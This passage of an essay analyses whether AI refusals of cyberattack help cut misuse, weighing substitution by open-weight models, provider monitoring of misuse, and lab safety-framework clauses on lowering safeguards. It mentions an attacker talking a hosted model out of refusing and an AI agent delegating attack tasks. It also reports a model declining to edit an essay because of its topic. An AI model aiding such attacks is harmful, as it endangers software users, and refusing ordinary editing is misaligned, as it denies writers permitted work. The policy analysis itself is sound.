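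The case also contradicts Saxe's claim that attackers avoid hosted models, at least for this attacker. The hacker wasn't very skilled and left a CV on the server used for the attacks. If many attackers are like this, models that were harder to talk out of refusing might stop quite a few of them. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with a small open-weight model like Qwen 3.6, but that is a prediction, and OALABS found that the hosted model supplied much of the technical skill.

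Saxe also opposes restriction for a reason the calculation leaves out. If American laboratories abandon the market for open-weight models, companies around the world may let Chinese models run commands on their servers. Saxe considers this a greater danger than the help that stronger American open models would give attackers. A security team that switches to GLM-5.2 after a refusal adds slightly to the dependence on Chinese models. If this risk is real, it should be counted in s, though a single team would hardly notice it.

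Bruce Schneier calls attempts at control "futile" in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on Schneier on Security. He points out that most controls apply in only one country and don't affect models that people run themselves. The software around a model, or harness, also matters. Schneier writes that the Czech company Aisle reproduced the vulnerability-finding results of Mythos using a smaller, cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness.

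Aisle's result is a good reason to think k is high for finding flaws. It is weaker evidence that k is high for turning them into working attacks, where Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models in government tests that July. Open models can have guardrails, contrary to what Schneier writes, although anyone with the weights can remove them. More importantly, a control can reduce harm even if it fails to stop a capability from spreading. The pornography laws cut viewing even though they were easy to evade.

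Schneier is more convincing about how refusals hurt defenders. As AI writes more of the world's software, attackers will use newer models against code that older models wrote, so defenders will need the newest models too. He adds that Fable 5 wouldn't edit his essay because of its topic and passed it to a weaker model. The loss to one writer is trivial, but L includes a great many losses like it.

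Academics who study attacks have a similar complaint. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that special access is much harder to get for research on offensive capabilities than for defensive work. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious people elsewhere. He also questioned leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, an objection that would apply even if refusals reduced misuse.

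### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models, mainly disputes the size of h. In early autumn 2026, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

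A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". It included flaws in the web programming language PHP and the software development platform GitLab. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it. He wrote that he should have explained what he meant by "fine", and that the word undersells the disruption for anyone who wasn't expecting a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to the AI safety writers who had described a new era of instability without predicting a catastrophe.

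The October disclosures don't settle the question, because a disclosed flaw isn't an attack and many disclosures come from defenders finding and fixing problems. Lambert gives the example of Epoch AI, a research group that used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. Finding the flaw is only one step in an attack, so h should be much smaller than the damage from a complete attack.

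But the earlier calm wasn't strong evidence either, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool and some break-ins stay hidden for months. GLM-5.3 is also only one model, and its record is weak evidence of what will happen when stronger ones follow. If Lambert is right about h, refusals of cybersecurity requests are probably too broad. His argument doesn't apply to biology, where a single successful attack could be far worse than a bad month for software companies.

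### Buying time and catching misuse

The laboratories don't claim that refusals will keep dangerous abilities from attackers for good. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to use that time to find and fix weaknesses before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

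In the calculation, this means k changes over time. Suppose k is only 0.2 when a hosted model gains a new ability, because no open-weight model comes close. With half the attackers switching, the refusals in the example prevent 90,000 units of harm, which outweighs their downsides. Some months later, an open-weight model has nearly caught up and k is 0.9. The same refusals now prevent only 55,000 units, which is too little to outweigh those downsides. On these numbers, a provider should refuse more when a model is new and relax its refusals as the alternatives improve.

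People outside the large laboratories also see value in a delay. In Interconnects AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert calls a lag of 6 to 18 months between closed and open models "a total blessing". Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the lag at about six months and argues that it would leave time to warn people and prepare, though the post is about AI takeover, not hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at only 4 to 7 months, so there may be less time than Lambert assumed.

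A delay is worth more if defenders use it to fix flaws, because those flaws stay fixed after attackers catch up. The formula doesn't include this benefit. But a filter that stops defenders from finding flaws wastes part of the delay it creates. OpenAI and Saxe both want defenders to have advanced AI, and they disagree mainly about whether defenders should have to prove their identity first.

The laboratories also argue that they can catch misuse on their own services. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, lists three claims that could justify releasing a dangerous model: the model refuses harmful tasks even under attack, monitors stop malicious users before they cause harm on an unacceptable scale, or everyone with access is trustworthy. So OpenAI accepts in principle that good monitoring could partly substitute for refusals.

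The framework doesn't cover how often monitoring succeeds. Providers do detect some large attacks, such as the operation Anthropic described in September 2026, in which one AI agent delegated attack tasks to others. Comparing monitoring with refusals requires knowing the share of attacks that providers stop before damage occurs, which providers can't calculate without knowing about the attacks they missed. Outside investigations like the one by OALABS could help, because they start from the attacker's files rather than the provider's alerts.

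### What safety frameworks say about weaker competitors

Several laboratories have already written something like k into their policies. According to Williams and colleagues, who work at or with the Centre for the Governance of AI, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 compared the risks of their own models with those of competitors' models. Some may reduce safeguards if a similarly capable model is already available with weaker ones.

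OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards in response to another developer's release. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has released a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

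The clause on competitors in OpenAI's framework requires a competitor's model to reach the same capability threshold, so a somewhat weaker open-weight model may not trigger it. In September 2026, days after GLM-5.3's weights became available, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model with critical cybersecurity capability and gave it stronger safeguards. OpenAI had said in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework, but that announcement concerned safeguards during training as well as at release and didn't mention the clause on competitors.

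Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) is looser and doesn't list conditions like OpenAI's. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that the risk added by its own release "is likely low". Google also says that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

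Anthropic's policy has changed the most. Williams and colleagues quote the May 2025 version, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

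In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still firmly promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, including its classifiers, whatever competitors do. It also promises that its most capable models will match competitors' safety measures if all of those competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. This reverses the usual worry, since competitors' strong safeguards would oblige Anthropic to be stricter. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, so it probably has little bearing on a refusal to explain an ordinary piece of malware.

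*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the February rewrite, notes that earlier versions of the policy always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about such limits is better than retaining promises the company wouldn't keep. But it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

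According to Williams and colleagues, a laboratory could lower its safeguards without increasing misuse only if attackers knew about the less-guarded model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. The first two conditions determine d. The third matters because an attacker might do the routine work with an open-weight model and need the hosted one only for the hardest step. A refusal at that step could prevent much of the harm, even though the open model was available.

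They also doubt that laboratories can judge one another's models accurately, because Anthropic couldn't tell for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a threshold. This is less of a problem for open-weight models, which any laboratory can download and test, than for competitors' hosted models, whose filters are hard to see from outside.

Even accurate judgements could weaken safeguards across laboratories, because the value of each laboratory's safeguards depends on what the others do. Suppose several laboratories refuse the same requests and an attacker's best substitute is an open-weight model with k at 0.6. Then one laboratory stops refusing. Its model is as capable as the others, so k rises to about 1, and switching between hosted services is easy, so d might rise to 0.9. The other laboratories' refusals now prevent 10,000 units of harm instead of 70,000, and each laboratory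 has a good argument for dropping its own. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, likewise warns that comparing risks with competitors could weaken standards collectively over time.

Courts might not accept the argument anyway. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, yet some courts would hold all the owners liable. A laboratory would also find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable if it had recognised the danger, guarded against it and then stopped because a competitor had no guardrails.
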